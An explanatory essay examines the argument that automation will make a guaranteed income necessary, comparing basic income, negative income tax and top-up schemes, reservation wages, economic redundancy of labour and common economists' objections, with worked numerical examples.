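# Whether Automation Would Make a Guaranteed Income Necessary, and What Higher Pay for Workers Would Do

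## The argument and the terms it uses

A guaranteed income is any scheme that assures people a regular minimum of cash whether or not they work. One forerunner was the lump sum that Thomas Paine proposed in 1797 for every citizen who reached adulthood, according to *What is Basic Income?*, an overview by Stanford's Basic Income Lab. Later supporters have ranged from socialists to free-market economists, and many of them wanted to relieve poverty or replace a clumsy welfare system. Since the 1960s, some supporters have also argued that machines will take over so much work that many people will be unable to live on wages, so the state will have to pay them an income.

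Set out in full, with its consequences for employers, the argument has five claims.

1. Automation removes many low-wage jobs.
2. Many of the people who lose those jobs can find no other job that pays better than a basic income.
3. They therefore need a guaranteed income.
4. The guarantee leads some people to work less.
5. Employers raise pay to keep their workers, with effects on prices, profits and jobs.

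Claim 1 is about technology, and claims 4 and 5 are about behaviour, namely how people respond to money and how employers respond to a shortage of staff. Claim 3 is about policy. Its "therefore" depends on two unstated premises, that a society should support people who cannot earn a living and that regular cash is the right way to do it. Claim 2 is about both technology and policy, because technology affects the wages on offer and governments set the basic income those wages must exceed. With a basic income of $40,000 a year, a great many Americans would have no job available that paid better, even without any automation. With a basic income of $3,000, almost any full-time job would pay more.

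### Three kinds of guaranteed income

A universal basic income (UBI) goes to everyone, and people who work keep all of it. With a UBI of $12,000 a year, a woman who takes a part-time job at $10,000 has $22,000. In *About basic income*, the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, defines the payment as regular, in cash, and paid to all individuals without a means test or work requirement. BIEN does not specify an amount. In *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, the Berkeley economists Hoynes and Rothstein (2019) require the payment to be enough to live on without other earnings. They also include plans whose payments shrink slowly as earnings rise, some of which other economists would call something else.

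A top-up guarantee raises income to a set minimum, so each dollar earned below that minimum cuts the payment by a dollar. If the minimum is $12,000, a woman who earns $10,000 receives $2,000 and ends the year with $12,000, the same total she would have had without working. American public assistance in the 1960s followed this rule in principle. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, objected that "additional earnings are taxed 100 percent" and found it hard to imagine a system less consistent with the value Americans placed on work.

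A negative income tax withdraws the payment gradually. At a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, the payment falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar a person earns. With a $12,000 guarantee, the same job reduces her payment by $5,000. She keeps the other $7,000 and has $17,000 in all. The best-known version is from the economist Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Each person could then earn $600 free of income tax, and Friedman proposed that the government pay people half of whatever part of that $600 they did not earn. Someone with no income would get $300, and someone who earned $200 would get another $200. Friedman conceded that this still weakened the incentive to work, but less than a top-up does, because an extra dollar of earnings always leaves the earner with more to spend.

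One formula covers all of these schemes. Moffitt (2003), in *Milton Friedman, the Negative Income Tax*, writes the benefit as B = G − tY, where G is the guarantee, t the withdrawal rate and Y the recipient's other income. A t of zero gives a UBI, a t of one gives a top-up guarantee, and anything between gives a negative income tax. The negative income tax payment runs out when Y reaches G/t, which is $24,000 in the $12,000 example.

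### Pay and the willingness to work

How much an employer will pay a worker depends on the worker's marginal product, which is the extra output from one more worker or one more hour of work. Suppose a fifth baker adds 40 loaves a day to a bakery that makes $3 a loaf after ingredients. That extra output is worth $120 a day, which is the most the owner will pay the baker in a competitive market. A sixth baker has to share the same ovens and adds perhaps 30 loaves, worth $90. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses this reasoning to argue that if AI systems greatly increase the supply of labour, each additional worker will add less output, and human wages will fall as a result.

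Labour supply is how many people want to work, and for how many hours, at a given wage. If 100 people in a town would take a warehouse shift at $15 an hour and 120 would take it at $18, labour supply there rises with the wage.

A guaranteed income can change labour supply in two ways, which economists separate because different schemes trigger them. Suppose a cleaner who earns $15 an hour starts to receive $500 a month with no conditions, and she drops her Saturday shift because she can now afford a day off. This is an income effect, because she has more money but the shift pays the same as before. Now suppose the payment also shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar she earns, so an hour on Saturday brings her $7.50 instead of $15. If she drops the shift for that reason, this is a substitution effect, a change in work caused by a change in the reward for an extra hour.

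A UBI by itself produces only the income effect, because no one loses any of it by working. Top-up guarantees and negative income taxes also produce a substitution effect, which is strongest under a top-up because an extra hour of work below the minimum adds nothing to a person's income. But a UBI has to be funded, and if the government does this by taxing earnings, the tax reduces the reward for an extra hour and creates a substitution effect too. For this reason, Hoynes and Rothstein regard the UBI as closely related to the negative income tax and less novel than it first appears.

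### Why most "UBI" trials paid only some people

Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost roughly $3 trillion, about 75 per cent of all federal spending in 2017. Leaving out people over 65 would save only about a fifth of that. Because of this cost, most proposals and trials in rich countries either pay less than a person can live on or restrict who can join.

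American trials show the scale of the compromise. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count at least 122 pilots run by researchers, charities and city governments between 2017 and 2025. The pilots paid about $481 million to some 41,000 people, and one year of the universal payment that Hoynes and Rothstein priced would cost about six thousand times as much. The average pilot paid $616 a month for a year and a half. Recipients were mostly poor. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, household income averaged about $19,000 before the payments began, and in a typical pilot about seven recipients in ten were women and about as many had children. Choosing poor households is sensible for an organiser with a fixed budget, since the payments raised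 their income by nearly 40 per cent on average, and the same money spread over everyone would barely raise anyone's income.

The Stanford lab uses "UBI" for payments to all members of a community and "guaranteed income" for payments to chosen residents. Some trials also differ from a UBI in other ways. Ontario's basic income pilot tested a negative income tax, which offered a single person up to $16,989 a year and a couple up to $24,027, less half of anything they earned. Such payments are neither individual nor unconditional, according to an LSE explainer.

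Selection limits what we can learn from the results. Landry (2024), writing for the Jain Family Institute, a research group that favours guaranteed income, warns against treating these pilots like clinical drug trials, in which success with a small group justifies adoption at scale. The problem is worst for claim 5. A pilot with a thousand recipients spread across a state can show whether people who get money work fewer hours, but it is far too small to affect the state's wages, so it cannot test whether employers would raise pay.

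### Where the argument comes from

According to Zamora Vargas in *Welfare without the Welfare State*, Friedman worked out the negative income tax in the early 1940s. In 1962 he based his published case for it on poverty. The automation argument reached the American public two years later. In *The Triple Revolution*, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines would need less and less human labour, that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and that every individual and family should have an adequate income as a right. The economist Robert Theobald made a similar case for a "basic living guarantee". In a passage reprinted in The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History*, he predicted that unemployment would rise among the unskilled, older workers and the young, and that no conceivable rate of economic growth could prevent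 it.

The committee's near-term forecast was wrong. American unemployment was about 5.5 per cent when the committee wrote, and tax cuts and other government measures to raise demand brought it down to about 4 per cent within two years. The National Commission, which Congress had set up to study automation, concluded that weak demand had caused the earlier unemployment, and summed up its view in the phrase "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It still asked Congress to give serious study to a negative income tax. It had in mind families without a breadwinner, people too old to work and people with disabilities, who it said were not necessarily victims of technological progress.

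The federal government took the proposal seriously for several years. The *Heineman Commission Proposal* describes how a commission that President Johnson appointed in 1968 recommended a universal negative income tax the following year. President Nixon proposed a version called the Family Assistance Plan, which Congress did not enact, and both major parties' candidates had guaranteed-income plans in the 1972 election, according to Equitable Growth's *The basic economics of a guaranteed income*. The idea also led to large randomised trials in the 1960s and 1970s, which Moffitt notes were meant to measure how the payments changed labour supply. Much of the prominence of claim 4 comes from these trials. The writers on automation had worried far less about it because they thought the economy would soon have little use for the extra hours.

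Interest then faded until about 2016, when it returned mainly because of fear of automation, according to the Stanford lab. In January 2016 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI, offered to fund a five-year study. In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) was "fairly confident" that some national version would come as technology continued to eliminate traditional jobs, and he wanted to know whether recipients would "sit around and play video games" or create new things. The same year, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi argued that societies might have to consider a basic income if displaced workers could not find new jobs, a view that IZA World of Labor's *Is a universal basic income the solution* (2016) discusses. AI executives still connect basic income with automation, although Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI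 leaders*, reports that Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough by themselves.

### How each claim can fail while the others hold

Some of the five claims could be true even if others are false. For example, automation might spare low-wage jobs and eliminate better-paid ones. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A junior analyst who loses such a job and finds only openings that pay less than a basic income would need support as much as a displaced warehouse worker would.

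Large numbers of jobs can also disappear without leaving the people who held them out of work. In the model of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the same technology can lead to mass unemployment or to a manageable rate, depending on whether new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows theoretically that total labour income need not collapse even as automation nears completion, provided that technology makes the remaining human work valuable enough or that capital grows fast enough. Even if total labour income holds up, the least skilled could earn very little, so claim 2 could still be true of them.

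If many people could not earn a living, a guaranteed income would be one remedy among several. The 1966 commissioners wanted the government to create jobs directly, starting with about 500,000 at a cost of $2 billion. Amodei has called for wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. The case for a guaranteed income can also hold up, as Friedman's did, even if everything the argument assumes about machines is wrong, because poverty has other causes.

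Claim 4 could also be wrong. Some advocates think that regular cash would help people get jobs by paying for child care or transport, and the recent American trials have found both increases and decreases in employment. Employers might still have to raise pay, because a worker with a regular income can refuse a poor offer and wait for a better one, and end up working as many hours as before.

Finally, people might work less without any rise in pay. The bakery owner who gains $90 a day from a sixth baker will not offer $100 to keep one, and may buy a machine instead. The argument is hardest to sustain here, because it begins with employers who have little use for a large group of workers and ends with employers who compete to keep staff. Both can be true at once, if machines take over bookkeeping while nursing homes run short of carers, but the people who need the guarantee and the people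 who get the raise would then be largely different. How much a fall in work matters also depends on the purpose of the guarantee. Hoynes and Rothstein observe that if a UBI is meant to make up for vanishing jobs, its effect on labour supply is secondary, and one might even hope that people would leave badly paid work. Supporters who see a UBI as a way to free people from welfare rules that punish earning want more people to work.

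Judging the argument therefore means answering several questions. What is the lowest wage that someone with a guaranteed income would accept (their reservation wage)? Would automation leave many workers with no job offer above that wage? If it did, would they need a guaranteed income, or would something else support them equally well? How much do people reduce their work when they receive money without conditions? How would a smaller labour supply affect output, tax revenue and wages? If employers raise pay to keep their workers, do customers, owners or other workers bear the cost?

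## When a job is worth taking on top of a guaranteed income

According to Claim 2, many people who lose their jobs to machines will find nothing that pays better than a basic income. But whether a job is worth taking depends on how much of the guaranteed income the worker would lose by taking it. A $1,000 job beats a $900 one because the worker gives up one to take the other, but taking a job does not always mean giving up a guaranteed income.

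Suppose the guarantee is $1,000 a month, and a woman with no other income can take a job that pays $900 a month for 80 hours at $11.25 an hour. If she takes it, she keeps the whole $1,000 under a UBI. Under a scheme with a 50 per cent withdrawal rate, her payment falls by $450, and under a top-up guarantee it falls by $900.

| Scheme | Payment while she works | Total income | Gain from the job | Gain per hour |
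|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | $1,000 | $1,900 | $900 | $11.25 |
| Negative income tax, 50% | $550 | $1,450 | $450 | $5.63 |
| Top-up guarantee | $100 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The job pays less than the guarantee in every row, but in two of them she is still better off taking it. A wage has to exceed the guarantee only if the scheme withdraws the whole payment.

In all three rows, the gain from a job that pays W is the larger of (1 − t)W and W − G, where G is the guarantee and t the withdrawal rate. The first amount applies while she still receives some payment, and the second applies once her earnings have reduced the payment to zero. Under a top-up guarantee t is 1, so a job adds only what it pays above the guarantee. A full-time job that pays $1,100 for 160 hours a month would add $100, or about 63 cents an hour. Moffitt (2003) shows in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare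 Policy* that someone on such a scheme will either do no paid work or earn more than the guarantee, because earning any less adds nothing to their income. Friedman later avoided this problem by suggesting a guarantee of $3,600 a year for a family of four, withdrawn at 50 per cent. A job that paid $3,000 would have left the family $1,500 better off.

The $900 gain under a UBI is before tax. If the government funds the UBI with a 50 per cent tax on all earnings, the woman pays $450 on her wages and ends up with $1,450, the same as under the negative income tax. Chang, Han and Kim (2024) show in *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* that the two schemes give exactly the same result whenever income tax takes the same share of every dollar and people face the same overall rate on an extra dollar under both.

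Full withdrawal has the advantage of costing less. Tromp, a researcher in Maastricht, simulated a guarantee with a 100 per cent withdrawal rate and found that the same budget could support a higher minimum than a UBI or a negative income tax would allow. But the simulation held everyone's working hours fixed, so it could not count the people who would stop working because their earnings no longer added to their income.

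### How existing schemes treat earnings

Austrian social assistance comes close to a pure top-up guarantee. According to the country chapters in the Council of the European Union's *The 2025 Minimum Income Report* (2025), each extra euro of other income cuts the benefit by a euro, and in 2025 a single adult's benefit and income together could generally not exceed €1,209.02 a month. The provinces may ignore up to 35 per cent of a recipient's pay for up to 12 months after she starts work. A €900 job adds €315 to her income with the full allowance and nothing without it. Provinces used the allowance in only 2,902 cases in 2023, when about 197,000 people received the benefit.

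Supplemental Security Income, an American payment to old or disabled people with little money, is much closer to a negative income tax. The Social Security Administration ignores the first $65 of monthly earnings, usually another $20, and half of the rest, according to its *Earned Income Exclusion (SSI eligible)*. Its *What's New in 2026?* lists the full payment for one person as $994 a month. Someone who gets that and takes a job paying $900 a month loses $407.50 of the payment and is $492.50 better off.

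Most European countries fall between these two. The European Commission's *The 2025 Minimum Income Report* (2026) lists 20 member states that ignore part of a recipient's earnings, ten that phase the benefit out over time and four that pay an extra benefit to people in low-paid work. Only Hungary has none of these measures. Belgium, Finland and Slovenia ignore a fixed amount of earnings. If a scheme with a $1,000 guarantee ignored the first $200 and withdrew the rest in full, a $900 job would add only $200 to a recipient's income, the same as a $200 job, so the recipient would have a reason to work a few hours but no reason to work more. These rules can encourage work only if recipients know about them. In Lithuania in 2024, about 62 per cent of recipients did not know they could go on receiving money after starting work.

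In these countries a full-time job nearly always passes the test in claim 2. In 2023, a single adult on minimum income had, on average across the EU, about half the net income of someone working full time at the minimum wage. Part-time jobs are more likely to fail the test. So are jobs that end other benefits, because a recipient may also have a housing allowance, free childcare or free public transport, and may lose all of these when the main payment stops. If a guarantee tops income up to $1,000, a job paying $1,100 adds $100, but if the job also ends a $250 housing allowance, the worker is $150 worse off. Arbital's *A quick econ FAQ for AI/ML folks concerned about technological unemployment* estimates that low earners usually lose about 70 cents of an extra dollar, and more than the whole dollar where a benefit stops abruptly. These figures are rough, since they come from a 2017 draft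 that specialists had not reviewed.

### The lowest wage a person will accept

A gain of $450 does not settle the matter, because the job also takes 80 hours of the woman's month. Economists call the lowest wage at which a person will take a job her reservation wage. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, work it out for a single worker who values two things, spending and free time:

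U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ)

c is what she spends in a month, c₀ is the least she can survive on, and ℓ is the share of her available time that she works, which leaves 1 − ℓ free. The function u gives her satisfaction from spending above subsistence, and v gives her satisfaction from free time. Both rise at a falling rate, so an extra $100 adds more to a poor worker's satisfaction than to a rich one's. Her spending is c = wℓ + T, where w is what she would earn if she worked every available hour and T is her income from other sources, such as land, shares or a guaranteed income.

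Suppose she needs $600 a month to survive and could work at most 320 hours. Her situation falls into one of three regions, depending on w and T.

She dies if T + w is less than c₀. With $100 from other sources and a wage of $1.50 an hour, she could earn $480 by working every hour, and the total of $580 would not keep her alive. Korinek and Juelfs consider this case unimportant in rich countries today, but they include it because automation might one day push wages that low.

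In the second region she works, either from need or by choice. If she has $100 from other sources and earns $5 an hour, she has to work at least 100 hours to reach $600, even if she would rather rest. Once T exceeds $600, she could live without a job, and she works only if the pay makes up for the free time she loses.

She does not work if T is above c₀ and w is at or below a threshold. That threshold is the reservation wage:

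w̄(T) = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

The symbol w̄(T) means the lowest full-time rate of pay that would draw her into work when her other income is T. The numerator, v′(1), is the satisfaction she loses per unit of time when she gives up the first sliver of her time and all of it was free. The denominator, u′(T − c₀), is the satisfaction she gets from one more dollar when she already has T − c₀ above subsistence. If she works a tiny share of her time, she gains that share times w × u′(T − c₀) and loses that share times v′(1). Work is worth taking when the gain is larger than the loss, so w must be greater than v′(1) divided by u′(T − c₀).

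Suppose u is the natural logarithm, so that an extra dollar is worth 1/(T − c₀), and v′(1) is 0.8. The threshold is then 0.8 × (T − 600). With a guarantee of $1,000, it is 0.8 × 400, or $320 for a month in which she works every available hour, which is $1 an hour. With a guarantee of $2,000, it is 0.8 × 1,400, or $1,120 for the month, which is $3.50 an hour. Doubling the guarantee makes the threshold three and a half times as high because only the money above subsistence counts, and that rises from $400 to $1,400.

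These thresholds are for the first minute of work. Real jobs usually come as a fixed number of hours, and she needs higher pay for later hours because she has less free time left. If v is 0.8 times the logarithm of free time, then with a $1,000 UBI she would take the 80-hour job for anything above about $104 a month. With a 50 per cent withdrawal rate she would need about $207, because she keeps half. Under a top-up guarantee she would need about $1,104, enough to replace the whole guarantee and pay for her time. The dollar amounts depend on invented figures, and most people would surely ask for more than $104. But the ordering of the three schemes does not depend on those figures, and neither does the result that pay just above a top-up guarantee is too low to make the job worth taking.

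A bigger guarantee also need not stop her from working. If she earned $11.25 an hour and could choose her hours, she would work about 201 hours a month with no other income, 162 with a $1,000 UBI and 122 with a $2,000 UBI. The model leaves out, among other things, the cost of finding a job and the taxes that pay for the guarantee. It also assumes that even the first hour of work is a sacrifice. Korinek and Juelfs defend this assumption because in some standard models without it, everyone does a little work at any wage.

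Ghatak and Maniquet (2019), in *Universal Basic Income*, use a similar model in which a person stops working once her other income is high enough relative to her wage. They point out that this income could be a partner's salary. Some people therefore have high reservation wages even in countries without a guaranteed income.

Mui and Schoefer, in *Reservation Raises*, measured these thresholds in representative surveys of Americans and Germans. They asked what percentage change in pay would leave each person indifferent between working and not working. Someone who earns $2,000 a month and would quit at anything below $1,800 has a ratio of 0.9. Many people were close to their threshold, so a 1 per cent change in pay would change the number who want to work by more than 3 per cent. For larger increases, the effect shrank towards half a per cent for each 1 per cent. People may not act as they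 answer in a survey, but the results suggest that a modest guarantee could strongly affect some workers' decisions and leave most others' unchanged.

In the model, claim 2 depends on the size of the guarantee. If the government doubled it from $1,000 to $2,000 and machines left every wage unchanged, people in the example whose work earns between $1 and $3.50 an hour would stop working. Using claim 2 to argue for introducing a guarantee therefore requires comparing wages with the cost of subsistence instead. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "economic redundancy of labour" for the case where the market wage is below that cost.

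### People with no job worth taking

Claim 2 covers people in very different positions, and the differences matter because the same remedy will not help all of them.

Some people can't get hired at any wage, perhaps because their mistakes cost an employer at least as much as their work brings in, so their marginal product is zero or less. Ghatak and Maniquet model such people as having a wage of zero, though they add that the condition may be temporary. Arbital attributes one explanation for long-term unemployment to the economist Tyler Cowen. Some job-seekers do damage at work, and former employers don't warn others about them for fear of lawsuits. Firms then treat everyone who has been unemployed for a long time as a bad risk, including people who would have done well. If that is right, a capable man can be unable to find work because employers can't tell him apart from the bad risks, and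 a trial period or a reliable reference would help him more than accepting a lower wage. For someone who truly produces nothing, the reservation wage doesn't matter, and his standard of living depends entirely on T.

A shop assistant whose work adds $12 an hour to what the shop takes in might be willing to work for $12, and the shop might be willing to pay it, but a $15 minimum wage would make that illegal. Payroll taxes and licensing rules can also keep him from being hired by adding to the cost of employing him. Automation can put people in this position without making them useless. For example, a self-checkout machine might cut the value his work adds from $16 an hour to $12. A wage subsidy of $3 an hour would get him hired. A lower minimum wage would too, but it would also reduce pay for others, and economists disagree about how many jobs minimum wages prevent.

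In the worked example, a woman who can earn about $3 an hour from online piecework accepts the work if she has a UBI of $1,000. With $2,000 she turns it down, although she is able and legally allowed to do it. Korinek and Juelfs do not count this as a loss of efficiency. In their view, she did the work before only because she was short of money, and an hour of her leisure is worth more than $3 of output.

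Ghatak and Maniquet are less comfortable with the result, because a UBI pays her as much as the man whom nobody would hire. They argue that if a government could tell the two apart, paying them the same would be hard to justify as fair. They think countries with formal labour markets can do so to some extent, by checking people's job searches and asking firms whether they would hire them. Benefit offices make this distinction crudely. According to the European Commission, more than half of EU countries require recipients to accept any job offer, even a short-term or unsuitable one. Yet they typically penalise only 1 to 6 per cent of recipients a year, and Spain never enforces its penalties. These penalty rates cannot show how many recipients are unwilling to work, because they depend on how closely benefit offices check.

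A mother of a small child may lose money by accepting a job she wants. Suppose the $900 job requires $700 of childcare and $250 of travel. Under a UBI of any size, she ends up $50 worse off, before counting her time. With a 50 per cent withdrawal rate, she is $500 worse off, because the scheme cuts her payment by half of her earnings without deducting her childcare and travel costs. If a subsidy halved her childcare bill, the job would add $300 under a UBI, but she would still lose $150 under the 50 per cent scheme. She would benefit most from cheaper childcare combined with a lower withdrawal rate.

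The European evidence suggests that obstacles like hers may matter more than the withdrawal rate. The Commission reports that the share of new earnings lost to tax and reduced benefits had no significant effect on whether minimum-income recipients moved into work. Only about a sixth of those without a job found one in the following year. The Commission says a lack of affordable childcare may be the main obstacle for families with young children, however strong the financial incentive. It also mentions a shortage of suitable jobs and of job counselling. The Commission calls the evidence patchy, and it comes from people who already receive means-tested support, so it may not apply to an accountant who has just lost her job to software. But it is a reason not to read too much into the arithmetic, because people may have no job to take even when working would leave them better off.

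In Austria in 2023, about 56 per cent of recipients were not available for work because they were too young or too old, ill, studying or caring for someone. About 33 per cent were unemployed and available. Another 8 per cent, some 16,500 people, had jobs and received the benefit on top of low pay, although for most of them somewhat higher pay would simply have meant a smaller benefit. Some may have been obliged to work, some may have expected their pay to rise later, and others may have wanted the job for its own sake.

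That last motive can be strong enough that someone would work without pay. Korinek and Juelfs extend their model to include what a person gets from work besides pay, such as company, structure or a sense of purpose. Suppose a woman with a $1,000 UBI is offered work in a bookshop she loves, and the pleasure of the first hour offsets 0.5 of the 0.8 she loses by giving up free time. Her reservation wage falls from $1 an hour to about 38 cents. If the pleasure is worth more than 0.8, her reservation wage falls below zero and she would work for nothing. A minimum wage might stop the shop from employing her at 38 cents, though she could still volunteer. Korinek and Juelfs point out that people who feel this strongly would keep working even if automation drove the market value of their work to zero.

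They doubt that most people feel this way. They cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide, and 65 per cent in the United States, are not engaged with their work, and infer that such people could give up their jobs in return for less than their current pay. That inference is weak, because someone can be bored at work and still miss the routine and the colleagues after leaving.

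Unpleasant work raises the reservation wage. If the smell and danger of a slaughterhouse add 0.4 to the disutility of the first hour, the reservation wage there is $1.50 an hour with a $1,000 UBI, against 38 cents in the bookshop. With a $2,000 UBI, the wages are $5.25 and $1.31. The gap grows from $1.12 to $3.94 because people with more money are less willing to put up with bad conditions for a little more. A guarantee would therefore affect employers with unpleasant jobs to fill long before it affected the bookshop.

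## Whether automation would leave many workers without such a job

A guaranteed income raises a worker's reservation wage, which is the lowest wage she will accept. A machine that can do her job reduces what an employer will offer her to do it. Claim 2 is true of her when the best offer she can find is below her reservation wage. How many people are in that position depends on wages across the whole economy, since someone who loses one job can usually look for another.

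### How a machine lowers pay

Suppose a warehouse pays its packers $16 an hour, and a new robot can do an hour's packing for $9, including its purchase price, power and repairs. No warehouse with competitors will keep paying packers more than $9. Korinek and Juelfs describe the machine's cost as a ceiling on the wage for the job, and the ceiling falls as machines improve. The ceiling applies only to work the machine can do, so packers who can earn more than $9 elsewhere will leave.

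Workers replaced by a robot can lower the pay of people whose jobs no machine can do. Suppose a town has 100 packers and 100 cleaners, all earning $16 an hour. Each person who joins the cleaners lowers the marginal product of cleaning by 5 cents an hour. If a robot replaces the packers and they all become cleaners, all 200 people have jobs but earn $11, so the cleaners lose as much as the packers. With a minimum wage of $13, firms would hire only 60 of the packers as cleaners, and the other 40 would have no work. The same robot can therefore cause a pay cut or unemployment, depending on how far wages can fall.

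Whether the woman in the earlier example would take the cleaning job also depends on the type of guarantee. With a $1,000 UBI, she would take it at either $16 or $11 an hour. With a top-up guarantee, she would need about $1,104 for 80 hours of work, so she would take the job at $16 an hour, which pays $1,280, but not at $11, which pays $880.

The example leaves out what happens to the money saved on packing. If goods become cheaper, the townspeople have more to spend, and they will spend some of it on cleaning. If that raises a cleaner's marginal product by $3, pay settles at $14. If the increase is $6, everyone earns $17 and the robot has made the whole town better off.

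The production formula in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* contains both forces. If people and machines are equally efficient and employers cannot easily swap one kind of task for another, one version of it is

Y = 1 / [(1 − I)²/L + I²/K]

where Y is output, L the number of workers, K the number of machines and I the share of tasks that machines do. The competitive wage is the marginal product of labour, which works out as ((1 − I)Y/L)². With one unit of workers, four of machines and half the tasks automated, output is 3.2 and the wage is 2.56. Now let machines take over three quarters of the tasks. Output rises to about 4.9, but the wage drops to about 1.5, because the same workers are crowded into half as many tasks. If the owners then double the number of machines, output reaches about 7.5 and the wage about 3.5, well above where it started, since the work that only people do has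 become the bottleneck. These values are invented, and the fall in the middle step is what Korinek and Juelfs call labour-saving progress in absolute terms. They distinguish it from a milder pattern, already visible in most countries, in which pay keeps growing but more slowly than output.

### Strong and weak redundancy

A lower wage may still be a living wage. When it is not, labour is economically redundant in Korinek and Juelfs's sense, and they distinguish a strong and a weak form. Labour is strongly redundant if, for any number of workers ℓ and machines m, some extra quantity of machines Δm satisfies

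F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m) and Δm < c₀ℓ

F is output, c₀ is again the cost of subsistence, and one unit of machinery is the amount that costs one dollar to use. The left-hand condition means that the economy could replace all its workers with additional machines and produce at least as much. The right-hand condition means that those machines would cost less than the workers' subsistence. If subsistence costs $600 a month, machines must be able to replace any worker's monthly output for less than $600.

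Once machines can do everything, even at enormous expense, cost is the only obstacle left. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if the cost halves about every two years, it falls from $1 billion to $1,000 in 2 × log₂(1,000,000) years, or about 40. Starting from $1 million, it would take about 20. The halving rate is an assumption based on the history of computer chips, and robots also need motors and metal, so the calculation is better read as an illustration of how little a high starting cost would protect workers than as a forecast.

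The weak form is easier to satisfy. It requires only that

F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀

where F_ℓ is the marginal product of labour. Some jobs may still need people. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy whose machines run all day but need a worker to press the on-switch every morning. Suppose it takes 1,000 people to do this and 100,000 want the work. Output without them would be zero, yet 99,000 others stand ready to replace anyone who asks for more, so the wage sinks towards the least that the job-seekers will take. Being indispensable as a group does nothing for the pay of any one member. The weak form also depends on how many people want to work, so a welfare scheme generous enough to thin out the queue could lift the wage back above subsistence.

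Rich countries are a long way from either condition. At $600 for a 160-hour month, redundancy would begin at $3.75 an hour, about half the American federal minimum wage. Machines would also make food and housing cheaper, so redundancy would require wages to fall faster than the cost of living. Korinek and Juelfs think wages probably would fall that fast if machines kept getting better than people at turning energy and raw materials into goods. Claim 2 could come true long before redundancy begins, because it depends on the size of the guarantee.

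### Four objections

Economists' usual objection is the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that each job a machine takes leaves one more person idle. Arbital illustrates it with 30 people who make 10 sausages in buns. Each sausage takes two units of labour and each bun takes one. A new machine then halves the labour needed for a sausage. The town could still make 10 and leave 10 people idle, but if people want more, all 30 can work and make 15, which raises the average from a third of a sausage in a bun per person to half. Similarly, farming once employed 98 per cent of the population and now employs about 3 per cent, and most of the rest found other work.

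Korinek and Juelfs accept all of this. In a well-functioning market, surplus workers push wages down until someone finds it profitable to hire them, so there is no limit to the number of jobs. Their claim is about what those jobs would pay. The sausage workers got richer because every sausage still needed a sausage-maker and a bun. Had the machine made both the sausages and the buns for less than a worker needs to live on, it would still be wrong to think the number of jobs is fixed, but the workers would be poor. Arbital suggests that people whom nobody else will hire could at least work for one another, but notes that they may own no land to farm or build on.

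A related objection is that new kinds of work have always appeared. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that 63.5 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also cite a growth model in which wages rise indefinitely even though machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks in every period. That result depends on people staying essential for the tasks that remain, which no economic law guarantees. Machines could do new tasks from the start. The historical pattern is also only about 250 years old, and living standards hardly changed for most of history before that.

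Even in the centuries when workers generally did well, new jobs did not protect everyone's pay. Large groups of less-educated Americans have seen their real wages stagnate or fall in recent decades, and Korinek and Juelfs cite research that attributes most of the decline to automation. Job counts would not have shown this, because new job titles were plentiful and unemployment was mostly low.

Comparative advantage, the principle behind gains from trade, is the objection that people most often misapply. In Arbital's example, Alice can grow 20 apples or 10 oranges with a unit of labour, and Bob, who is better at both, can grow 50 apples or 100 oranges. With 10 units of labour and no trade, Alice could grow about 67 of each fruit. If she grows only apples, she has 200, and can swap 100 of them for 100 of Bob's oranges to have 100 of each. Bob gains as well, because growing 100 oranges takes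 him one unit of labour and growing 100 apples would have taken two. By the same reasoning, people would still have something worth selling to machines that were better at everything.

That is true, but Alice may gain from trade and still be unable to live on what she earns. Trade theory takes a country's workers as given, whether or not their output covers their upkeep. An employer who can choose between a worker and a machine does consider that. Another example from Arbital fits displaced workers better. Wisconsin sells cheese to Ohio until Michigan learns to make it more cheaply. Wisconsin is hurt by Ohio's freedom to buy from Michigan, not by its own. In the same way, a translator benefits from having translation software but loses when her clients have it.

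The remaining objection is that customers will want a person to provide some services, whatever machines can do. Korinek and Juelfs call these nostalgic jobs and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. The jobs would survive only if customers could tell a human from a machine, which may be hard if a robot priest listens better and has learned to make occasional mistakes. Customers would also have to keep preferring people when machines did better, for instance when an automated judge was less biased, and they would need enough income from wages, shares or land to pay for the services. Korinek and Juelfs agree that pay could stay above subsistence if enough such jobs remained. Of the four objections, only this one gives a reason for wages to hold up, and it depends on how many of these jobs there are relative to the workers who want them. If a country needs 50,000 human priests and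 judges and has 20 million applicants, the on-switch problem returns.

### Displacement against new work

Suppose machines take over 3 per cent of a country's jobs every year and wages do not adjust. If new tasks employ another 2.8 per cent each year, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points in ten years. If they employ 1.5 per cent, it rises by 15 points. The outcome in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* also depends on the balance between jobs lost and jobs created. But the simulation cannot show which outcome to expect, because how much displacement turns into unemployment is a setting in the model rather than an estimate from data.

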